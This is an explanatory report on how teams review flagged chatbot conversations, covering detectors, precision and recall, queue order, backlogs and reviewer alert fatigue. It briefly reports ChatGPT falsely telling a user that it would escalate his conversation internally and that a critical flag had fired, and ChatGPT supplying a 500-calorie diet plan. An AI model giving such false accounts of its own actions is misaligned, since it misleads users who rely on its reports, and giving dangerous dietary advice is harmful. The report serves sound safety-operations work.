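# Human review of flagged chatbot conversations: screens, queues, sampling and reviewer wellbeing

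## How people review the conversations of a deployed chatbot

In human review, people read some of a chatbot's conversations with users to find those in which somebody may come to harm or is misusing the service. A user may talk about suicide, plan an attack or run a fraud, or the chatbot may give dangerous advice. Any organisation that offers a chatbot to the public can face such cases, whether it is a company with hundreds of millions of users or a charity with an advice bot on its website.

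No staff can read every conversation, so software makes a first selection. A *detector* is any automated method for doing this, from a list of keywords to a language model that processes the whole conversation. It puts a *flag* on a conversation to mark it for human review. Users can also flag a conversation by reporting something they have seen. Flagged conversations wait in a *review queue* until *reviewers* read them and decide what each one shows.

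### From a message to an outcome

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), for example, describes the whole review process for ChatGPT conversations, from detection to appeal. Suppose a man has spent several evenings complaining to ChatGPT about the manager who fired him, and now asks what time the firm's car park empties. Nothing is wrong with the question on its own, but OpenAI points out that some risks become clear only over a long conversation, or across several.

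Software acts on a conversation before any person reviews it. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for violence but still answer factual or historical questions about it. Separate systems examine what the user wrote and the account's activity. OpenAI says these systems include classifiers (models that sort text into categories, usually with a score for each), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images.

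Much of what these systems detect does not have to reach a reviewer. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user or blocks the reply. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that, under newer measures, ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats.

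OpenAI has published little about the queue where the man's conversation would wait if it did go to a person. The closest description is a passage in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) about "specialized pipelines", which send the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to a small team with the authority to ban accounts. OpenAI does not disclose how many conversations are waiting or in what order the team reads them.

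OpenAI has its reviewers weigh the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, as well as the sentence that triggered the flag, because an automated system can pick up a signal without capturing intent. The man may just want to collect his tools without meeting anyone, or he may have asked about ammunition on Tuesday. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, lower its priority, or find that the man has broken the rules. If the offence is bannable, OpenAI bans his account and any others he holds and tries to stop him from opening new ones, though he can appeal.

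If the conversation points to serious real-world harm, the reviewer passes it to a more senior or specialised person for deeper investigation, a step called *escalation*. The investigators rate the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. When they see an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police, a step called *referral*. Referral does not require the user to have named a target, a weapon and a time. This step came under public scrutiny after the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

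OpenAI handles talk of self-harm differently. In August 2025 it was not referring such cases to the police, citing privacy. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may now receive a notice when the system and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a scheme that lets adults name a friend or relative in advance. The software first tells the user that it may notify this contact. A small, specially trained team then reviews the situation, and the contact receives a short message, without any of the chat, only if the team sees a serious safety concern. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour.

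This account is OpenAI's description of its own work, and it includes almost no numbers. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave that figure without the number of users or conversations behind it, or a total for any earlier quarter. The number of referrals alone doesn't show whether the process was careful. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to particular measures. Its account is therefore useful for little more than identifying the stages of review.

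### Reading for safety and reading to improve the model

People also read chats to grade and improve the model's answers, and this work is easy to confuse with safety review. Safety review usually starts from a flag. The reviewer asks what is going on with the user and whether anyone needs to act, and the result is a decision about an account or a person. Grading starts from a broad stream of users' prompts, and the reader judges how good the reply was. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that hundreds of contractors do this grading for OpenAI.

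Software can do some of the grading as well. OpenAI's alignment blog describes AI judges that search millions of conversations for faults in the model's behaviour, including some that users apparently did not notice. Such work may improve the chatbot for everyone without helping the person in a particular conversation when they need it. A grader can also come across a suicidal user, so an operator that runs both kinds of review has to decide beforehand where to send that conversation.

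### Who does the work

Large companies have specialist teams for safety review, but these teams tend to be small. OpenAI describes as "small" both the group that handles threats to others and the one behind Trusted Contact. The summary of Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that faces millions of messages and cannot keep up. Contractors are the other common source of labour. Social media companies have long hired outside firms to moderate posts, and OpenAI's April account does not specify whether its "trained personnel" are employees.

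In a small organisation, the same work falls to two or three people who also answer support mail, fix bugs and write the usage policy. They have no night shift and no psychiatrist to consult. Someone must still go through OpenAI's stages of noticing a conversation, reading it, deciding what to do and sometimes calling the police, but one person may do all of this in an afternoon, escalating cases by asking the founder.

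Until recently, a team like this had poor software options. A presentation by ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools, a non-profit organisation) lists the obstacles: industry tools that cost too much, long application procedures, and platforms that each rebuild the same basic functions. Some small platforms do not know that they need such tools. In response, ROOST offers two free, open-source programs, Coop and Osprey. It bought the technology for Coop from a company called Cove, while the chat platform Discord developed Osprey and donated it (ROOST, 2025).

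Coop is a program that people use to review conversations flagged by a detector or a user. Flagged conversations enter review queues, routing rules send each one to the right people, and the program logs every decision, according to ROOST's *Coop* page. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* describes additions in the 2026 release that let an administrator turn on appeals or require reviewers to choose a policy reason before they act. Coop also files reports of child sexual abuse material with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. A team can run Coop on its own servers, which keeps users' conversations in-house, or pay someone else to host it.

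Osprey is a rules engine that works at an earlier stage. It checks a stream of events, such as messages and logins, against the team's rules, and it lets an investigator search past events for patterns. A rule might pick out any account that makes the same threat in three separate conversations. Osprey handles more than 50 million events a day in production at platforms such as Bluesky, according to ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*. ROOST acknowledges in *Osprey 1.1.0* that the rule language takes some learning, and plain-language queries are still in preparation. Osprey and Coop do not yet work together, but ROOST is building a link that would feed reviewers' decisions in Coop back into Osprey's rules.

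For a team of three, Coop is probably the one to install first. It spares the team from building its own review tool or reading conversations in a spreadsheet, and it can take its flags from a ready-made detector such as OpenAI's moderation service. Osprey is built for far more traffic than a small chatbot has. There is little evidence that either program helps a small team find more real problems. ROOST quotes one unnamed adopter that estimates a 95% saving on safety tools, but that adopter serves tens of millions of users. The chief executive of Kyodo, a messaging platform, credits Coop with catching threats that had gone unnoticed. Both are testimonials from satisfied adopters that don't count what the software missed, and neither concerns a small team with a chatbot.

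### The numbers a small team faces

Suppose a chatbot holds 50,000 conversations a day, and 1 in 1,000, or 50 a day, contains a serious problem. Three reviewers can read 300 conversations a day, or 100 each, which leaves less than five minutes per conversation in an eight-hour day. These figures are invented, but a small operator could face similar ones.

The *base rate* is the share of all conversations that contain the problem, here 0.1%. Reviewers need a detector because this rate is so low. If the three reviewers picked their 300 conversations a day at random, they would find a serious problem about once every three days, while 150 or more occurred in the same time.

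A detector typically gives each conversation a score, and the operator chooses a *threshold*, the score above which a conversation gets flagged. Suppose that 50 of a day's conversations contain a real problem, and that the detector flags 300 conversations, including 30 of those 50. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that contain a real problem, here 30 out of 300, or 10%, so the other 270 flags are false. *Recall* is the share of conversations with a real problem that get flagged, here 30 out of 50, or 60%, so the detector misses the other 20.

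Moving the threshold trades precision against recall. With a higher threshold, the detector might flag only 100 conversations, 20 of them real problems. Precision doubles to 20% and reviewers have fewer conversations to read, but recall falls to 40% because the detector misses ten more problems. A threshold can also be badly set. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that ChatGPT had let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated the severity, and said that it was tuning its thresholds.

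Reviewers can work out precision from their own decisions. Recall is much harder to know, because the missed conversations are not in the queue. A good score on one problem also does not carry over to another. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts that OpenAI's investigators once searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

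### What counts as success

A review process succeeds if it finds real problems while there is still time to act. The time available depends on the case, and reviewers' office hours matter. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a user of Anthropic's chatbot Claude who claimed on a Friday afternoon to have bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man later said he had been joking, and a spokesperson called the outcome the process "working as intended". Three reviewers who work Monday to Friday would have left a message from Friday night unread for more than two days, however good their detector was.

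Success also means missing few cases, and a miss can happen at any stage. The detector may score a conversation too low, the conversation may sit too far down the queue, or a reviewer may read it and dismiss it. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of such a failure. These misses all look the same to a parent who hears nothing, but the team needs to know which stage failed, because a better detector does not help if a reviewer dismisses real cases.

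Finally, reviewers have to stay accurate and well. A former reader in the Pulitzer Center story used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. In the example above, the queue contains 30 real problems a day, so each of the three reviewers reads ten conversations about things like suicide, violence or abuse every working day, or more than 2,000 a year.

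## From detector to queue: false flags, capacity and reading order

The detector in the example above missed 20 of the day's 50 real problems. The team could lower the threshold to catch more, but it already gets 300 flags a day, as many as three reviewers can read. A team can ease this conflict by choosing its detectors well and rechecking flags before a person sees them. When there are still too many flags, it has to decide which ones to read first.

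### Kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a keyword list, which flags every message containing certain words or phrases. A team can write one in an afternoon, and a reviewer can always see why it flagged something. But it may flag a student's message that her essay is killing her, and miss a man's message that he won't need the flat after Friday. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, ran into this problem when they tried to measure how often AI models had refused to carry out parts of a cybersecurity exercise. They found a few refusals by searching the models' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but when they read transcripts by hand, they found other clear refusals with no obvious keyword. The wording also varied from one generation of models to the next, and it probably varies even more among people in distress.

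A classifier handles varied wording better because it learns from examples, and the team can adjust the score at which it flags a conversation. OpenAI offers a free one, the Moderation API. According to ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0*, its categories include violence, self-harm, harassment and sexual content involving minors, and OpenAI limits how many requests each account can make. OpenAI runs a specially trained version of the same classifier on shared ChatGPT conversations and on GPTs, the customised chatbots that users build. The Moderation API is the obvious first detector for a small team because it is already trained. However, it only covers the categories OpenAI chose, so a team worried about users who believe the chatbot has given them a mission needs something else.

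A language model can fill that gap, because the team describes the problem in plain words and the model processes the whole conversation. The team can instruct it to allow for jokes, fiction and homework. It is slower and costs more per conversation. Dubois and colleagues find such models promising for some explicit signals, but say that their effectiveness varies with context. They suggest asking the model for a confidence rating and including an "other" category, with room for an explanation, to catch unforeseen problems. They also suggest running several models on the same text to find cases that are hard to classify. A small team could send the conversations that its models classify differently to a human reviewer.

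User reports can reveal problems that nobody foresaw. Khaleej Times recounts that in March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders got a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Those emails alerted the company to a kind of harm its investigators were not yet looking for.

Reports are only useful if somebody deals with them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported harmful ChatGPT output to OpenAI and published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. In one of the exchanges it prints, ChatGPT offers a five-day version of a 500-calorie diet, with a warning that it is unsafe. Twenty reports are a small sample, and OpenAI may have read some that it did not answer, but a user who hears nothing has little reason to send a second report.

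Some users also try to report a problem to the chatbot itself. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who had believed for nearly a month that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally" and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag. Adler calls these false promises. A small operator can prevent them by connecting the chatbot to a real reporting function, or by instructing it to give users the address of a form. The team can usually read every such report because there will be few of them.

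### Messages, conversations and accounts

Any type of detector can examine single messages, whole conversations or an account's full history. Checking single messages takes little computing power and can produce a flag while the user is still in the chat. But a detector that checks one message at a time would not flag the fired man's question about the car park, though one that covers the whole conversation might.

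Checking whole conversations takes more computing than checking single messages, so the team has to decide when to do it. If the detector runs after every message, it reprocesses the earlier text each time. If it runs once a night, a flagged conversation can be almost a day old when it enters the queue. A reasonable compromise is to run a classifier on each message and, about once an hour, a language model on each conversation.

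The choice also affects how many false flags reviewers get. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and the typical conversation has 30 messages. If the errors are independent, a harmless conversation has a 0.99^30, or 74%, chance of getting through without a flag, so the detector would flag 26% of harmless conversations. To flag only 1% of them, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 3,000. In practice errors cluster, so the real figure would be lower than 26%. For example, a user who writes a crime novel sets off the same false flag repeatedly. Even so, a team that compares two detectors needs to know whether their error rates refer to messages or conversations.

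The team can detect a pattern across an account only if it can link the user's conversations. A chatbot on a charity's website, where nobody logs in, may have no way to link them, and adding one would mean tracking people who came for confidential advice.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose the team lowers its threshold until the detector flags 80% of the conversations with a real problem and 1% of the harmless ones (its *false-positive rate*). The detector now flags 40 of the 50 real problems and about 500 of the 49,950 harmless conversations. Reviewers get about 540 flags a day, with a precision of 7%. Compared with the stricter threshold, the detector catches ten more real problems but raises 230 more false flags.

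A vendor could truthfully call this detector 99% accurate, since it classifies 99% of conversations correctly. But a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. Accuracy means little when the base rate is so low, so a team choosing a detector should ask for recall and the false-positive rate instead.

The same detector has much higher precision when the base rate is higher. Suppose a mental health charity runs a chatbot that holds 1,000 conversations a day, of which 20 (2%) contain a serious problem. The detector flags 16 of these and about ten of the harmless conversations, so its precision is 62%. Precision measured on another service is therefore a poor guide to the precision a team will get on its own.

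Few operators publish data from which to estimate a base rate. OpenAI did so in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The Decoder reports OpenAI's estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, 0.15% show signs of emotional dependence on the chatbot, and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. Among roughly 800 million weekly users, that makes 1.2 million people in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third. OpenAI cautions that the figures are rough and that the groups overlap.

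If a small chatbot had 10,000 weekly users who resembled ChatGPT's, about 15 of them would show signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm each week. This estimate helps with planning, but it is a count of users, and one user may hold dozens of conversations in a week. Many of the 15 would need a kind and sensible answer from the chatbot more than a reviewer's decision.

### False flags in school monitoring

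American schools have used software to flag worrying text for years. The school district of Lawrence, Kansas, began using one such program, Gaggle, in November 2023. The Associated Press obtained the district's data through a public records request and found that Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months (Fortune, 2025). School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues.

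That puts precision at a little over a third, far higher than the 7% in the example. The comparison is loose, because Gaggle monitors pupils' files and emails, and the base rate in a school may differ from a chatbot's. The officials who judged the alerts may also have been wrong about some. The figures don't measure recall, because nobody counted the pupils in trouble whom Gaggle missed. According to the Associated Press, companies don't disclose their rates of false alerts, so the public can learn them only where a school has kept its own records.

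Homework caused more than 200 of the false alarms in Lawrence, over a quarter of the total, and a single cause of that size is worth fixing. A chatbot team can look for similar causes by having reviewers pick a reason, such as fiction, homework, song lyrics or a figure of speech, from a short list each time they dismiss a flag. After a few hundred decisions, the team will know which exception to write first.

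In one photography class, Gaggle wrongly flagged students' photos as nudity, and the school called the students to the principal's office. The software had already deleted the photos from their Google Drives, and the students could prove the mistake only because some of them had copies on their own devices. Software that acts on a flag before a person has read it should at least keep the evidence that person will need.

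Flagged material is also dangerous to store. When reporters asked the public schools of Vancouver, Washington, what kind of content Gaggle flagged, they were accidentally given access to almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents. Newsday reports that the files had no password or firewall, so anyone with the link could read them. A chatbot's review queue is the same sort of collection, because the detector picks out the most private things users wrote.

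Lawrence has since stopped using Gaggle. Current and former students, some of them journalists on school publications, sued the district for unconstitutional spying. The district asked a judge to dismiss the case, partly because it had dropped the program. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district did not tell the court it had moved to ManagedMethods, a competitor that offers the same kind of surveillance.

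### How a backlog grows

In the example, 540 flags arrive each day and three reviewers read 300. If they start with the oldest, as most people would, the backlog grows by 240 a day. After ten days, 2,400 flags are waiting. A flag that arrives then waits eight days to be read, and one that arrives after a month waits 24. The reviewers still find about 22 real problems a day, since 7% of the flags they read are real, but each problem is more than a week old.

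OpenAI's overloaded reviewers may face the same problem. According to the Pulitzer Center, they get to the darkest chats "too late to help". As long as more flags come in than reviewers can read, the delay grows every day, even if they work quickly and carefully.

Reading the newest flags first would serve users better. Reviewers would still find 22 real problems a day, but on the day they occurred. The other 18 would probably never be read. Reading the oldest first would reach those cases eventually, but many would be past help by then. Choosing a method that abandons some people is uncomfortable, but an overloaded team is already doing so, and reading the oldest first spreads the harm to everyone in the queue by delaying every review.

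To keep up with 540 flags a day, the team would need to grow from three reviewers to six. Weekends widen the gap, because three people who work five days a week read 1,500 flags, an average of 214 a day over the full week. Even the stricter detector, whose 300 flags a day match what the team can read on a working day, would leave it 600 flags further behind every week. A team should compare its weekly flags with its weekly reading, and leave some slack for illness and holidays.

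### Rechecking flags before a person sees them

A *second-stage filter* is a slower, more accurate model that rechecks flags before they reach a reviewer. A team can use a slower model here because it processes only the 540 flagged conversations, not all 50,000 that the detector processes. The filter is usually a language model with detailed instructions.

Suppose the filter keeps 90% of the real flags and drops 80% of the false ones. That leaves 36 of the 40 real problems and 100 of the 500 false flags, so reviewers now get 136 flags a day with a precision of 26%. The filter also drops four real problems a day, in addition to the ten that the detector missed.

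This is better than going back to the stricter threshold, which gave the reviewers 300 flags with only 30 real problems among them. It also leaves the team time to clear the backlog. If the filter rechecks the 2,400 old flags, about 600 remain, and the reviewers can get through those in four days alongside the new ones.

The team could also use its spare time to review more flags, by lowering the detector's threshold again. Suppose the detector then flags 90% of the real problems and 2.5% of the harmless conversations, or almost 1,300 conversations a day. If the filter works as well on these as it did before, it passes on about 290, 40 of them real problems. The table compares the four arrangements.

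| Arrangement | Flags to read per day | Real problems among them | Precision | Real problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold, no filter | 300 | 30 | 10% | 20 |
| Lower threshold, no filter | 540 | 40 | 7% | 10 |
| Lower threshold, filter | 136 | 36 | 26% | 14 |
| Lowest threshold, filter | 290 | 40 | 14% | 10 |

Three reviewers who take weekends off can handle only one of these loads, 136 flags a day. A team with weekend staff might prefer 290, which finds four more real problems a day but requires reading 154 more conversations.

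The filter's figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) recommend the same two-stage arrangement for hospitals that use language models. Automated judges would screen output often and cheaply, and people would review the cases the judges flag. This proposal is not backed by a trial, and they stress that the judges must also be validated.

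A small team can test a filter by running it on flags its reviewers have already decided and counting how many real problems it would have dropped. At 7% precision, 200 old flags contain only about 15 real problems, too few to distinguish a filter that keeps 90% of them from one that keeps 75%. To collect 100 real problems, the team needs about 1,350 decided flags, which take all three reviewers four and a half days to read. That is a manageable amount of work, and the team should do it before using the filter to hide any flags.

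The detector and the filter may also share a blind spot. If both are poor at slang or Portuguese, for example, the filter will drop the few such cases that the detector caught. Reviewers won't notice unless the team has them read a sample of what the filter drops.

### What to read first

When reviewers can't read every flagged conversation the same day, the order of the queue decides who gets help. Three things matter in setting that order: likelihood (how probable it is that the problem is real), severity (how much harm it would do) and urgency (how much worse things get if nobody reads the conversation for another day). Many teams will be tempted to sort by the detector's score because it is already available, but the score is at best an estimate of likelihood.

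Suppose one flag has a 90% chance of being a petty fraud and another has a 30% chance of being a suicide plan. A queue sorted by likelihood puts the fraud first. If the team rates the severity of the fraud at 2 and the suicide plan at 10, then multiplies severity by likelihood, the fraud scores 1.8 and the suicide plan scores 3, so the suicide plan rightly comes first. The severity ratings are moral judgements that the team has to make for itself, preferably in writing and before a crisis.

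Urgency is better treated as a deadline than as another number to multiply into a priority score. A user who describes abuse that ended ten years ago may have suffered more than anyone else in the queue, but it makes little difference whether a reviewer reads the conversation tonight or tomorrow. If a user writes that she has just taken an overdose, an hour may be too long to wait. The team might set a time limit for each kind of harm and have reviewers take the cases closest to their limit first, using severity and likelihood to choose between cases with similar time left.

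The multiplication only works if a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of a real problem, and classifier scores often aren't accurate probabilities. Scores from two different detectors may not be comparable either. The team can correct for this using past review decisions. If reviewers found a real problem in 12 of the last 100 flags that scored around 0.3, the team should treat a new flag with that score as having a 12% chance.

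With 540 flags a day and time to read 300, reviewers who read in random order find about 22 of the 40 real problems. With a perfect ranking they would find all 40. No real ranking is perfect, but even a mediocre one should recover several of the 18 that would otherwise go unread. Once a filter has cut the queue to 136, reviewers read every flag the same working day in any order. Ranking then only gets the urgent flags read some hours sooner, which still matters for the overdose.

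Crisis Text Line, an American service in which volunteers counsel people by text message, orders its queue by risk. Software estimates each person's risk from their first messages, and those at highest risk go ahead of people who wrote earlier. A chatbot's review queue can be ordered the same way. But while people who text a crisis line are asking for a person and know they are waiting, chatbot users usually don't know that a queue exists. They therefore don't complain when the order is wrong, so the team has to check it.

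When a queue ranks flags by score, reviewers never reach the ones at the bottom if new flags keep arriving above them. The team then never finds out whether the low scores were right. One remedy is to raise a flag's priority the longer it waits. Another is to set aside part of each day, say 30 of the 300 readings, for the oldest flags regardless of score.

ROOST's free review program, Coop, has routing rules that can send flags with higher scores to higher-priority queues. It shows reviewers how many flags each queue holds and whether the queue is within its time target. Reviewers choose which queue to open, so a small team should agree on who takes which one. Otherwise, the most distressing queue may be left until last.

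### One case per user

A ranked queue can still waste a lot of reviewers' time if the same person keeps appearing in it. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, whose transcripts are longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. If every flag on a conversation like that entered the queue separately, several reviewers might each read a fragment and dismiss it, and none of them would see that Brooks had been losing touch with reality for weeks.

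Reviewing teams should merge all flags on the same user into one case and give it to one reviewer, who reads it with the whole history. The most serious flag should set the case's place in the queue, because averaging would rank a case with one grave flag and twenty trivial ones too low. Repeated flags can also raise a case's priority, since a user flagged on five separate evenings is probably a greater worry than one flagged once.

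When a new flag arrives after a reviewer has closed a case, the software should reopen the case and show the reviewer the previous decision and the reasons for it. If the software only adds the flag to the closed file, nobody will read it. A user whose joke a reviewer dismissed in March could then write something quite different in June and get no attention.

Merging also changes the statistics, so a team's figures from before and after it starts merging are not comparable. If 136 flags a day come from 90 users, reviewers have 90 cases to read, though a case takes longer to read than a single flag. Precision may go up or down, depending on whether real problems or false alarms repeat more often.

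### Separate queues, nights and weekends

Large companies can give each kind of harm its own queue, with specialists in fraud or eating disorders. For a team of three, this is usually a mistake. If each reviewer takes one queue, one may have nothing to do while another falls days behind. A shared queue avoids this because whoever is free takes the next case. Two queues are probably enough for a small team, one for cases where someone may soon be hurt and one for everything else. All three reviewers clear the urgent queue first. The reviewer who knows the most about a subject can still take cases on that subject from the shared queue.

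Even in a short queue, urgent flags can wait too long if nobody is there to read them. With the filter in place, the team in the example gets 952 flags a week and can read 1,500, so it can take weekends off and catch up by the end of Tuesday. But 72 of the flags that arrive on Saturday and Sunday are real problems. The delay hardly matters for a fraud, but it could matter a great deal for a threat like the one the Claude user made on a Friday afternoon.

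Three people cannot staff a night shift, but they can take turns being on call. They should be woken only for the few flags that the filter rates as both grave and immediate, since a reviewer who is woken by repeated false alarms may sleep through a later alert. The person on call also needs the authority to act. If only the founder may call the police and the founder cannot be reached, waking the reviewer achieves nothing. If the team cannot manage even an on-call rota, the operator should make sure the chatbot immediately gives users in danger the number of a crisis line, and should not let them think that somebody is watching.

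### Reading everything

A service with few enough users can do without flags. In the 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, staff read all the conversations. Reading everything avoids a detector's misses and false flags, though a tired reader can still overlook something.

Reading every conversation does not scale. At 100 conversations per reviewer per day, the 50,000 in the example would take 500 reviewers, and 49,950 of the conversations would contain nothing serious. The three reviewers, working five days a week, could read everything only if the chatbot held no more than about 210 conversations a day, seven days a week.

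Many new chatbots start below that level. Their operators would benefit from reading every conversation for the first few weeks, because they would learn how their own users talk about trouble and get a first estimate of the base rate. They could also use their decisions on these conversations, including real problems that a detector would have missed, to compare detectors later. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, however, a month of reading 200 conversations a day would turn up only about six real problems.

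## What many false flags do to reviewers' attention

About three out of four flags in the example are false even after the second-stage filter, and about 13 out of 14 are false without it. A reviewer who has just dismissed 40 false flags in a row may open a conversation with a real problem and not recognise it, an error the calculations so far have not included. This decline in attention and response after many false or repeated alerts is usually called *alert fatigue*.

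"Alert fatigue" can mean at least three things. Reviewers may distrust a detector because it is usually wrong, they may overlook a problem because they have stopped expecting one, or they may just be tired. The cause matters because rest won't restore reviewers' trust in a bad detector. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and from experiments with images, so it may not apply to people reading chats.

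### Distrust of a detector that is usually wrong

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to alerts in their patient records over three and a half years. Almost 1.3 million were reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, and another 326,000 warned of drug interactions or allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

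Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference, which suggests that the reminders reduced acceptance more than the amount of work did.

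Ancker and colleagues also checked whether people stop responding to an alert because they have seen it too often. If so, acceptance of a new reminder should start high and then decline. Only one of six new reminders followed that pattern, and it was for flu vaccination, where patients who came late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. But an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite found that doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

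The New York study used repeated alerts as a stand-in for useless ones, because nobody could check over a million alerts by hand, and it did not establish which dismissals were mistakes. Its setting also differs from chat review. An alert interrupts a clinician who is trying to treat a patient, whereas reading flags is a reviewer's main task, so reviewers are probably less inclined to dismiss a flag unread.

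Security analysts are a closer match to chatbot reviewers because checking alarms is their job. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied analysts' views of the false alarms their tools produce. They argue that alarms which are easier to interpret would reduce "alarm burnout" and help analysts make better decisions. The study is qualitative, so it can't show whether analysts who get more false alarms miss more attacks.

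Some people switch alerts off as well as ignoring them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitors, covers 48 studies of alerting, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and sometimes deliberately switched alarms off.

### Problems that reviewers have stopped expecting

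A reviewer can trust the detector, read carefully and still miss a problem because problems are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

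Chat reviewers see only flagged conversations, so the rate that matters for them is the queue's precision, the share of those conversations that contain a real problem. A second-stage filter raises that share, so it may help reviewers notice real problems as well as save them time. But some problems stay rare even in a good queue. A reviewer who sees several suicidal users a day may see only one person planning an attack in a year.

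Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to examine why people miss more targets when targets are rare. They found no consistent change in people's ability to tell targets from harmless objects, but a large shift towards demanding more evidence before reporting a target. The shift was not reliably smaller among professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than among novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average effect may be somewhat smaller.

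The shift was greater when people learned after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms there was nothing to find. Chat reviewers seldom learn what happened to a user whose flag they dismissed, so they may be less prone to the effect.

Reviewers may also make the opposite mistake and see warning signs in harmless messages. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff who check identity documents, describes an experiment in which people sorted coloured dots into blue and purple. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some purple dots blue. Similarly, a reviewer who rarely sees a suicidal user might start to treat gloomy poetry as a warning sign. It is hard to predict which mistake will be more common in chat review, where the main difficulty is interpreting what someone meant.

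If reviewers do become too reluctant to report problems, they probably all will, and a majority vote then offers little protection. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. This can happen when each reviewer is more likely to miss a problem than to recognise it. If three reviewers judge independently and each has a 40% chance of recognising a problem, the chance that at least two recognise it is only 35%. A team worried about misses should have a second person check any case that concerns even one reviewer.

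### Hours of reading

Attention may also fall as the day goes on, but the classic vigilance experiments are a poor fit for chat review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in those experiments watched for brief signals that then disappeared, while a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. A conversation stays in view in the same way.

A test by Anthropic is closer because it involved people monitoring an AI system. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, can ask the user's permission before running a command. According to Hyrax, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. A classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline.

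Tiredness can't be the main explanation for these results, since the testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands is more tired but has also learned to expect harmless commands, so either or both could explain the later decline. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it used the comparison to justify making automated approval the default on several plans.

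Evidence from hospital shifts is no clearer. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who got fewer than ten. But the nurses judged their own vigilance, and those with more alerts may also have had sicker patients.

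### When dismissing flags is reasonable

It may be unfair to attribute high dismissal rates to fatigue, because if 93% of flags are false, a good reviewer dismisses 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives users' 97% approval rate as a sign that review can become habitual, but acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe commands. A 97% approval rate would be right if 97% of the commands were safe.

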